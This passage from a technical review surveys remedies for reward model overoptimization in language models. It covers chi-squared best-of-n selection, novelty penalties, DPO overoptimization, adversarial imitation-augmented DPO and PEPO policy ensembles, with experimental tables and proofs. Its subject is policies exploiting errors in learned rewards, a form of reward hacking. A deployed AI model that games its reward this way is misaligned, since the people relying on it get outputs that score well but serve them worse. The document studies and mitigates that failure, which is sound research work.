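Suppose the reference model writes five kinds of response equally often, with learned rewards of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. With $\beta = 0.25$ the threshold is 1/3, and the kinds with rewards of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 appear 13%, 33% and 53% of the time. Best-of-20 returns the highest-scoring kind 99% of the time.

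The algorithm first draws n responses and sets the threshold so that their average weight is 1. It then goes through samples one by one and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, scaled so that it always accepts a response with the maximum possible score. It returns the first response it accepts. In the example, the acceptance probabilities for the top three kinds of response are 25%, 62.5% and 100%.

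No response becomes more than $1 + R/\beta$ times as likely under the target policy, the same limit as in χPO. With rewards from 0 to 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, this limit is 11, so the bad kind of response in the first table stays at or below 1.1%, however large n is.

The limit also keeps the number of samples manageable. The method needs on the order of $R/\beta$ samples, times a logarithmic factor, before it is likely to accept one. Rejection sampling for the KL-penalized policy can need on the order of $e^{R/\beta}$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, $e^{R/\beta}$ is about 22,000, while $R/\beta$ is 10.

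With enough samples, the shortfall has the same bound, up to a constant factor, as when the chi-squared penalty is part of training, and this bound does not depend on n. At the best $\beta$, it is on the order of the ideal $\sqrt{C^\dagger}\,\epsilon$. The bound guarantees a minimum level of performance, but performance may not improve steadily as n grows. If the method does better than this minimum at some n, it can still fall back towards it at larger n.

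### Results at 8,192 samples

Huang and colleagues tested the method on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), college mathematics and chemistry questions from the MMLU benchmark, and competition mathematics (MATH). They generated about 20,000 responses to each question and repeatedly drew subsets from them. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percent, at n = 8,192 relative to a single sample. OASST is the smallest of their four reward models, with 1.4 billion parameters, and ArmoRM is the largest, with about 8 billion.

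| Policy and task | OASST, best-of-n | OASST, chi-squared | ArmoRM, best-of-n | ArmoRM, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Llama 3B, GSM8K | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Phi-3-Mini, MATH | +3.3 | +3.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |
| Mistral 7B, MATH | −20.1 | +10.3 | +102.1 | +91.4 |

Across all 44 published combinations of policy, task and reward model, the chi-squared method did better in 28, worse in 15 and equally well in one. Which method did better depends almost entirely on the reward model. The chi-squared method won 20 of 22 comparisons with the two smaller reward models but lost 14 of 22 with the two larger ones. Many of the differences are within the margin of error.

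The comparison also favors the chi-squared method, because the researchers used the best $\beta$ for that method but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They report that the two methods perform similarly when n is also well tuned, as the theory predicts for right-or-wrong answers.

With some reward models, best-of-n accuracy kept rising up to the largest n. On one GSM8K question, ArmoRM gave its highest score to a correct answer, so more samples could only help. Caution has a downside and no benefit in such cases. A small test on 128 open-ended questions was too noisy to distinguish the methods.

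Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Best-of-Tails*, from n = 1 to n = 1,024. The performance of best-of-n typically rose and then fell, while that of the chi-squared method stopped improving early but held steady. They trace the difference to how the learned rewards are distributed for each prompt. When high scores are rare, a cautious rule rarely picks those responses and misses real gains. When many responses score near the maximum, aggressive selection mostly exploits errors in the learned reward. Their own method uses the top scores to estimate how many responses are clustered near the maximum, then chooses a penalty between KL and chi-squared for each prompt. It reached higher accuracy than the chi-squared method and did not decline as n grew.

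Some of that early levelling-off may come from their version of the chi-squared rule, which weights each response in direct proportion to its reward and has no threshold. In the example with five kinds of response, it would return the best-scoring kind 40% of the time at any penalty strength. In the version with a threshold, lowering $\beta$ can raise that share to 100%.

Sriraman and Block propose a simpler way to cap the search, which is to draw n responses and return one at random from the top $1/M$. With $M = 16$, this is best-of-16 when n = 16 and a random pick from the top 100 when n = 1,600. Apart from a small sampling error, no response becomes more than $M$ times as likely as it is in a single draw. Their bound on the loss contains n only in a term of order $1/n$, so extra samples cannot make the bound worse. They also prove that the chi-squared method's loss in win rate can be arbitrarily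 many times larger than this rule's. Both results are theoretical, and $M$ still needs tuning.

### Subtracting a novelty score

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider the chi-squared method too conservative and lower the scores of individual responses instead.

Their novelty score comes from a network that learns to imitate part of the reward model. At a chosen layer, the reward model represents a prompt and response as a list of numbers, $T(x,y)$. A second, smaller network $P$ learns to predict those numbers on responses that the policy itself wrote to ordinary training questions. The reward model stays frozen, and the training needs prompts but no preference labels. The method then picks the candidate with the highest value of

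$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\big\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\big\rVert^2$$

Because $P$ was trained only on typical responses, its predictions should be worse on unusual ones. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used this kind of prediction error the opposite way, as a curiosity bonus that encourages an agent to explore unfamiliar situations.

Unlike ensemble disagreement, the novelty score contains no information about the comparisons, so it can be low for a familiar kind of response that the reward model scores inaccurately and high for an unusual one that it scores accurately. The novelty score measures distance from a sample of ordinary responses, as a support restriction does, so it may catch an error that a whole ensemble shares, such as a high reward for an absurdly long answer, if $P$ predicts that answer's representation poorly. However, it enters the objective as a penalty that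 a high enough reward can outweigh.

Yu and colleagues avoid ensembles mainly because training several reward models takes a lot of compute. Their penalty takes two extra network passes per response, about as much work as computing the reward.

### Accuracy up to 512 samples

The main experiment used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and the OASST reward model. The novelty network trained only on GSM8K questions, so MATH-500 (500 harder mathematics problems) and BigBench-Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) test it on unfamiliar prompts. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

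| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Novelty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Reward minus novelty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K, but accuracy still ended 1.5 points below its peak. On BigBench-Hard, the combined score lost 7.5 points.

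The middle row is more surprising. Choosing the most typical response and ignoring the reward beat the reward model on every task. It also beat the combination on both unfamiliar tasks, so the reward did harm there even with the penalty. The reward helped only on GSM8K, where it added about one point.

Part of the benefit may come from formatting. The GSM8K prompt asks for the final number after a special marker, and in the paper's example the reward model ranks a wordy wrong answer without the marker first out of 1,000. The novelty score lowers it to 996th, which the researchers attribute to the missing format. Accuracy on BigBench-Hard is also only 1.7%, lower than guessing should achieve on a benchmark where many questions offer only a few options, so the reward model was probably choosing responses with no readable final answer. A simple format check might have prevented some of the same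 failures, but the main results include no such baseline.

On GSM8K, accuracy at n = 512 was 72.5% with a weight of 0.2 on novelty, 80.2% with 0.6 and 81.0% with 0.8. A weight of 0 uses reward alone, and 1 uses novelty alone. When $P$ learned to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's own representation, accuracy never exceeded 74.9% at n = 512, so the method depends on features that the reward model has learned.

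Larger versions of $P$ halved the prediction error but were no better at detecting unusual responses. They ended at 78.4% to 80.2%, against 81.3% to 82.2% for the small versions. The researchers' explanation is that a very good predictor also predicts unusual responses well, so they no longer stand out.

Yu and colleagues also prove that the penalty helps in a simplified setting, where responses are normally distributed points and the learned reward is right along some directions but can be wrong along the others. In this setting, the advantage over best-of-n grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n}$. The proof assumes that the novelty score picks out the directions in which the reward is wrong, and a bias towards a familiar style would violate this assumption.

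### What each method needs

The chi-squared method requires only samples and scores, so it works even when a developer can access the reference and reward models only through an interface. Its guarantee depends on the reward model's average error on the reference model's responses, whatever form the errors take. The novelty penalty requires access to the reward model's internal layers and a set of typical prompts, and it works only if overrated responses look unusual in those layers. Both methods have a strength setting, which was tuned in these experiments by checking answers against the ground truth.

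The novelty penalty scores all n candidates every time, while the chi-squared method stops at the first response it accepts and needs fewer samples on average when $\beta$ is larger. When the chi-squared method accepted none of its n samples, Huang and colleagues used best-of-n instead, which slightly lowered accuracy at some settings.

The main difference between the methods is clearest when n is very large. Suppose one response in 10,000 is excellent and looks ordinary. With enough samples, best-of-n with the novelty penalty can select it, while the chi-squared method with $\beta = 0.1$ and rewards from 0 to 1 will return it at most 11 times in 10,000. That limit becomes an advantage if the rare response is bad but overrated and ordinary-looking.

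No published result compares the two approaches at the same large n. The chi-squared and novelty-penalty papers both tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K with OASST. The chi-squared method improved accuracy over best-of-n by a relative 10% at n = 8,192, and the novelty penalty improved it by a relative 13% at n = 512. These sample sizes differ too much to rank the methods, and no one has reported results for the novelty penalty beyond n = 512. Coste and colleagues tested cautious ensembles up to n = 12,500 and found no decline in performance, but they used a learned gold model as the judge.

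### Both kinds of remedy on the same candidates

In *DARC*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared penalties with restrictions. They applied every selection rule to the same fixed pool of candidate responses for each prompt in MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and several people rated the chosen responses.

Two of the rules penalize the reward. One uses the novelty score of Yu and colleagues. The other, a dropout penalty, scores each response repeatedly with random parts of the reward model switched off and subtracts the spread of those scores. A third rule, regularized best-of-n, restricts outputs by favouring candidates close to the others in an embedding space. A fourth comes from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), Khalaf and colleagues' analysis of the shapes the true-reward curve can take. This rule draws a random number of samples and tunes the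 average number to stop where more optimization no longer raises the true reward.

| Selection rule | Average rating | Worst tenth of prompts | Average rating, most disputed fifth of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary best-of-n | 7.56 | 6.73 | 7.62 |
| Novelty penalty | 7.82 | 7.15 | 7.81 |
| Dropout penalty | 7.73 | 7.19 | 7.88 |
| Regularized best-of-n | 7.71 | 7.26 | 7.95 |
| Tuned number of samples | 7.79 | 7.12 | 7.83 |

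All four methods beat ordinary best-of-n on every measure, and the differences among them are small. The novelty penalty had the highest average of the four, while the restriction did best on the worst prompts and on those where raters disagreed most. The researchers' own rule, which picks the least controversial of the near-best candidates, averaged 8.08, higher than any of the four.

This comparison used only one pool size, so it ranks the rules at a single level of selection pressure. Raising n would also greatly increase the computation the restriction needs, because regularized best-of-n compares every candidate with every other. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 takes 10,000 times as many comparisons.

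## Direct preference training when the source of the data is unknown

DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, so there is no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. It also trains only on the responses in the dataset, whereas PPO scores fresh samples that may be unlike anything people compared. DPO policies still get worse under heavy training. The remedies are hard to apply in practice because public preference datasets often mix answers from many models, and developers cannot calculate how likely some of those models were to write a given answer.

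### Overoptimization without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. The three methods apply different losses to the same margin $m$, which is the preferred response's value of $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ minus the rejected response's. DPO minimizes $-\log\sigma(m)$, which keeps falling as $m$ grows. IPO minimizes $(m-1)^2$, which is lowest at $m = 1$, and SLiC minimizes $\max(0, 1-m)$, which is zero once $m$ reaches 1.

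The researchers trained each combination of loss and model size at seven values of $\beta$ to vary the policy's KL budget, which is larger when $\beta$ is smaller. GPT-4 then compared the policies' summaries of 256 held-out posts with human-written ones. As KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell for all three losses. Policies with a large budget often reached their highest win rate after a quarter of one pass through the data, so the decline can begin before any comparison is repeated.

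The smallest policy moved furthest from the reference model at a given $\beta$ and overoptimized almost immediately. The largest was more robust and showed little or no decline with IPO. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on dialogue data followed the same pattern under DPO and SLiC.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, $d(a - b\log d)$, also fits these curves if the win rate replaces the gold reward, but not noticeably better than a parabola in $d$, the shape they found for best-of-n.

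A developer gets little warning of the decline. Among policies of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the policy's implied reward in ranking pairs predicted the win rate. Barla and colleagues likewise found that the DPO checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was not the best one available.

### How probability moves to unseen responses

The DPO loss contains only the ratio between the probabilities of two compared responses. It does not fix how much probability the pair gets in total. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, illustrate this with three responses and a single comparison, in which A beat B. The reference model gives A and B equal probability, so the loss is

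$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

and it reaches its minimum whenever $\pi(B) = 0$ and $\pi(A)$ is above zero.

| | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Reference model | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.68 |
| One DPO solution | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Another DPO solution | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

Both solutions fit the comparison perfectly, but one is worse than the reference model because half of its responses are ones that nobody compared.

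Rafailov and colleagues describe the general case as a regression with one equation for each comparison and one unknown for every possible response to every prompt, so the unknowns vastly outnumber the equations. Under mild conditions, infinitely many policies then minimize the loss, and some of them favour responses absent from the data. Contradictory labels can satisfy these conditions. For example, if one person prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, any policy that favours A and B equally minimizes the loss. This includes a policy that gives each of them half the probability and one that almost always answers C.

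The network and the course of training determine which solution DPO finds. In a toy experiment, the researchers trained a small recurrent network to choose a path through a tree, first on three example paths and then on one comparison. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths that were not in the data. Results varied between DPO runs, as expected when many solutions are equally good. A single comparison is an extreme case, but real datasets also cover only a tiny share of possible responses.

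Some loss of probability on the preferred responses is normal. If developers have already fine-tuned the reference model on those responses, almost any change from that model makes the responses less likely on average. In the summarization runs, the win rate improved at first as the preferred responses became less likely, and declined only later.

Rafailov and colleagues also suggest a link to the runaway value estimates of offline reinforcement learning. A DPO policy's token scores can be read as action values $Q$, with the value of the text $s$ written so far given by

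$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

The sum runs over every possible next token, including those that never follow this text in the data. As $\beta$ shrinks, $V$ approaches the highest $Q$, which may belong to an unseen token and be an overestimate. This would explain why a weak penalty does so much damage, although none of the experiments isolates the mechanism.

### From an adversary to an imitation loss

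Liu and colleagues start from a game between the policy and an adversary who chooses the reward model:

$$\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{ \eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big) + \mathcal{L}(r) \Big\}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons, $\eta$ sets the weight of the game, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is a baseline, such as the distribution of preferred responses. The adversary tries to shrink the policy's lead over the baseline but is penalized for choosing a reward model that explains the comparisons badly. Lowering high rewards that the data do not support therefore incurs the smallest penalty. The pessimistic reward model of Xu and colleagues uses the same idea, with best-of-n in place of the policy.

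Solving this game directly would mean training two networks against each other. Reversing the order of play avoids that. If the adversary picks $r$ first, the policy's best reply is the known solution $\pi_r \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, which earns a penalized reward of $\beta\log Z(x)$. The adversary's problem becomes

$$\min_r \Big\{ \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\beta\log Z(x) - r(x,y)\big] + \mathcal{L}(r) \Big\}$$

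As in the derivation of DPO, $r = \beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$, so the square bracket equals $-\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The reference model does not change during training, so its term drops out and leaves

$$\min_\pi \Big\{ \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) \Big\}$$

The first term is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating the baseline responses. In the three-response example, it selects the policy that always answers A.

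The imitation term raises the probability of the preferred response itself, at the expense of every other response. A larger $\beta$ would not have this effect. It changes how strongly each comparison affects the policy, but the comparison still only raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one.

For the original game, Liu and colleagues prove that the shortfall against any well-covered policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. Their coverage coefficient measures how much larger a reward model's error could be on that policy's responses than on the compared pairs. Because it compares errors instead of probabilities, evidence about one response can count for similar ones. The bound also contains the target policy's KL divergence from the reference model, divided by $\sqrt N$. With 60,000 comparisons and a divergence of 100 nats, that term alone is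 0.41 reward points.

They tested the imitation term on two 7-billion-parameter models. One was based on Mistral and trained on UltraFeedback, and the other was based on Gemma and trained on a smaller mixture of datasets.

| Measure | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, with imitation | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against reference model | 77.3% | 79.0% | 67.3% | 71.7% |
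| MT-Bench score, out of 10 | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

Every difference favours the imitation term, but most are small. In direct comparisons on 150 prompts, it beat DPO 56% of the time with Mistral and 54% with Gemma. The standard error is about 4 points, so neither result is clearly different from a tie.

Liu and colleagues also report that preferred responses kept a much higher probability during training, which they take as evidence of less overoptimization. This evidence is weak because the added term trains the policy to keep that probability high, and the summarization runs showed that the probability can fall somewhat while the policy improves. A stronger test would have varied $\beta$ or the length of training and tracked the win rate.

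### When the order of play matters

Reversing the order of play is safe if the set of possible reward models is convex, meaning that the average of any two models in the set is also in the set. The set of neural networks of a fixed size is generally not convex. Huang and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail without convexity. They use a two-prompt version of their example with four responses, where the comparisons include neither a rare excellent response nor a rare worthless one.

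Suppose there is one prompt and only two possible reward models. The models agree on the common responses but disagree on two rare ones. The first model gives one rare response the top score of 1 and the other 0, and the second model reverses these scores. Both models fit the data equally well.

If the policy moves first, the adversary can choose a reward model that makes any rare response the policy favours worthless. The policy therefore does best by mostly choosing the common, decent response. At $\beta = 0.1$ it gives that response 97% of the time and gets an average true reward of 0.50. If the adversary moves first, it has to commit to one reward model, which the policy then exploits. When that model is wrong, the policy gets only 0.20, as in the earlier example.

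Adding the average of the two reward models to the set would fix this. The average gives both rare responses a reward of 0.5, so the adversary would select it, and the policy would again choose the decent response.

The imitation term cannot break the tie, because neither rare response is in the data. In the two-prompt version, if $\beta$ is at most $1/(2\log N)$, the shortfall is at least 1/16 with a probability that does not vanish as $N$ grows. The proof assumes that training resolves the tie in the worst way. It also allows only two policies. A real network could make the decent response more likely at the expense of both rare ones, and the imitation term would reward that. The counterexample therefore rules out a general guarantee, but it is poor evidence that the method fails in practice.

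### Preference data from many models

UltraFeedback contains four answers to each prompt, some from proprietary models such as GPT-4. The version commonly used for DPO pairs the answer that GPT-4 scored highest with one of the other three. An outside developer cannot calculate the probability that a proprietary model would assign to a new answer, so they cannot compute the coverage coefficient or the chi-squared divergence from the data.

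A developer can train a model to estimate the data distribution, as BSPO does. χPO uses the reference model in place of that estimate, which can make it treat the best-tested answer as unreliable. Barla and colleagues argue that DPO with an imitation term has a similar weakness, because its guarantee requires a baseline that the data cover. This objection seems less serious because the imitation loss requires only samples from the baseline, and the preferred responses in any preference dataset can serve as those samples. The missing convexity is the larger gap in the method's theory.

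### Several policies in place of one

Barla and colleagues propose an alternative, pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization (PEPO), which measures coverage through disagreement among policies. It splits the comparisons into $k$ separate parts and trains one DPO policy on each. The policies share a frozen network and differ only in small adapters, each of which adds about 0.5% to 1.5% to the parameter count.

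Each policy $\pi_j$ implies a reward of $\beta\log(\pi_j/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, up to a constant for each prompt. As with ensembles of reward models, these constants have to be aligned before a minimum means anything. PEPO does this by subtracting $\zeta_j(x)$, the average of $\log(\pi_j/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the other parts' responses to the same prompt. The cautious reward is then

$$r^-(x,y) = \beta\min_j\left[\log\frac{\pi_j(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \zeta_j(x)\right]$$

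Putting it into the usual formula $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r^-/\beta)$ cancels the reference model and gives

$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \min_j\; \pi_j(y\mid x)\,e^{-\zeta_j(x)}$$

For example, suppose the adjustments are zero and three policies choose among three responses.

| Response | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Minimum | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
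| B | 45% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| C | 5% | 55% | 45% | 5% | 10% |

Two of the three policies like C, and a plain average would give it 35%. PEPO gives it 10% because policy 1 disagrees.

Nobody can add up the minimum over all possible texts, so PEPO uses rejection sampling. It draws a response from one of the policies and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that policy's probability. If it drew from policy 1 in the example, it would accept A 80% of the time, B 11% of the time and C always, so it would need two draws on average. The more the policies disagree, the more draws it needs. Barla and colleagues suggest that a model could answer "I do not know" after too many rejections.

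### Why disagreement can stand in for the data distribution

The theory also makes each policy slightly cautious. If a response won $w$ of $n$ comparisons with another response, the policy learns a preference probability of $w/(n+2)$ instead of $w/n$. One win in one comparison counts as 33% instead of 100%, while 80 wins in 100 count as 78% instead of 80%.

Suppose people prefer a response 70% of the time, and each of three policies is trained on 100 comparisons of it with the same alternative. The lowest of their three estimates is about 65% on average. With four comparisons each, it is about 34%. The response with fewer comparisons scores far lower even though people like it just as much. The number of comparisons therefore serves the same purpose as $\pi_{\text{data}}$, without anyone having to calculate a probability.

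Separate parts make the label noise independent. For any one pair of responses, the chance that every policy's estimate is too high is at most $e^{-2k/7}$, so enough policies make the lowest estimate a true lower bound for all pairs at once. The argument for lower confidence bounds then applies, and the shortfall against a target policy is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^\dagger\, e^{R}\,|X|\,|A|^2\,\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

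where $C^\dagger$ is the target's coverage coefficient, $R$ the range of rewards, $|X|$ the number of prompts and $|A|$ the number of responses. Unlike χPO, PEPO achieves the square root of $C^\dagger$ without a setting that depends on its value.

The proof treats the problem as a table with a separate entry for every prompt and response. This limits the result severely, because the bound grows in proportion to the number of possible responses, $|A|$, which has a thousand digits for 200-token texts. The proof also requires $\tfrac72\log(|X||A|^2/\delta)$ policies, or about 16,000 for a single prompt with texts of that length.

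A tabular analysis also leaves out how networks generalize, so the proof does not cover errors that the policies share from starting with the same pretrained network.

The published proof has a weak point even when the policy is a table. It treats the policy's estimate as arbitrary for pairs not seen in training, but then applies the formula $w/(n+2)$, which would make the estimate zero. For language models, nearly every pair is unseen. According to Barla and colleagues, the most important open question is whether a guarantee can be proved for general policies when the data distribution is unknown.

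### One token at a time

Rejection sampling was slow on real models. As training continued, the policies agreed on fewer whole responses, and the sampler kept reaching its limit of about 16 attempts. Answering and scoring the 805 AlpacaEval prompts took about 80 hours on one GPU. For the large experiments, PEPO therefore takes the policies' minimum probability for each token and rescales these minimums to sum to one over the vocabulary, which cut the time to 1.25 hours.

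The shortcut cannot account for what a policy writes later. Suppose two policies each begin with A half the time and B the other half. Both write E after B, but after A, one writes C 99% of the time and the other writes D 99% of the time.

| Response | Minimum over whole responses | Exact PEPO | Token-level PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 0.5% | 1% | 25% |
| A, D | 0.5% | 1% | 25% |
| B, E | 50% | 98% | 50% |

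The exact rule avoids A because the policies differ on what follows it. They do not differ at the first token, so the token-level rule has already written A by the time a difference appears.

Barla and colleagues justify their guarantee for the token-level version by arguing that its implied reward estimates are even lower than the exact ones. This is true, since a sum of minimums never exceeds the minimum of the sums. But they also assume that the token-level policy is the best one for those estimates, and in this example it is not. Their bound also contains an error term for the token-level estimates, and they do not prove that this term shrinks with more data.

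### Results and the number of policies

In the UltraFeedback experiments, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged each trained model's answers against the initial model's. On the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr and Mistral and the 8-billion-parameter Llama, DPO's win rate rose during the first few epochs and then fell sharply. PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off if the ensemble was large enough, which took two policies for Zephyr and Mistral and three for Llama. Barla and colleagues report that PEPO also did well on the 34-billion-parameter Yi.

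Using more than two policies lowered the win rate on Zephyr and Mistral, presumably because each policy then learned from less data. In a small simulation with 20 possible responses, PEPO found the best one with every ensemble size tried, and three policies learned fastest. The theorem requires 32 policies for 95% confidence. With three, its bound on the chance of an overestimate is 42% for each pair, so the guarantee does not explain the good results at this size.

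PEPO, the ensemble of DPO policies, beat χPO in the earlier comparison, but each figure in that comparison comes from one training run. The comparison with DPO plus an imitation term is less informative because that version imitated both preferred and rejected answers, whereas Liu and colleagues imitated only the preferred ones.

PEPO produces a rule for combining several policies rather than a single set of weights, so developers cannot use its output as the starting point for another stage of training. Generating each token also requires running every policy.

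It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from caution. To make rejection sampling practical, Barla and colleagues replaced the minimum with the average of the policies' probabilities minus 0.1 standard deviations. The theory calls for subtracting $\sqrt{k-1}$ standard deviations, or 1.4 for three policies, so this version is close to a plain average. It needed only about 1.2 attempts per answer and had a higher win rate than the token-level minimum. Plain averaging also did well in the reward model ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues.
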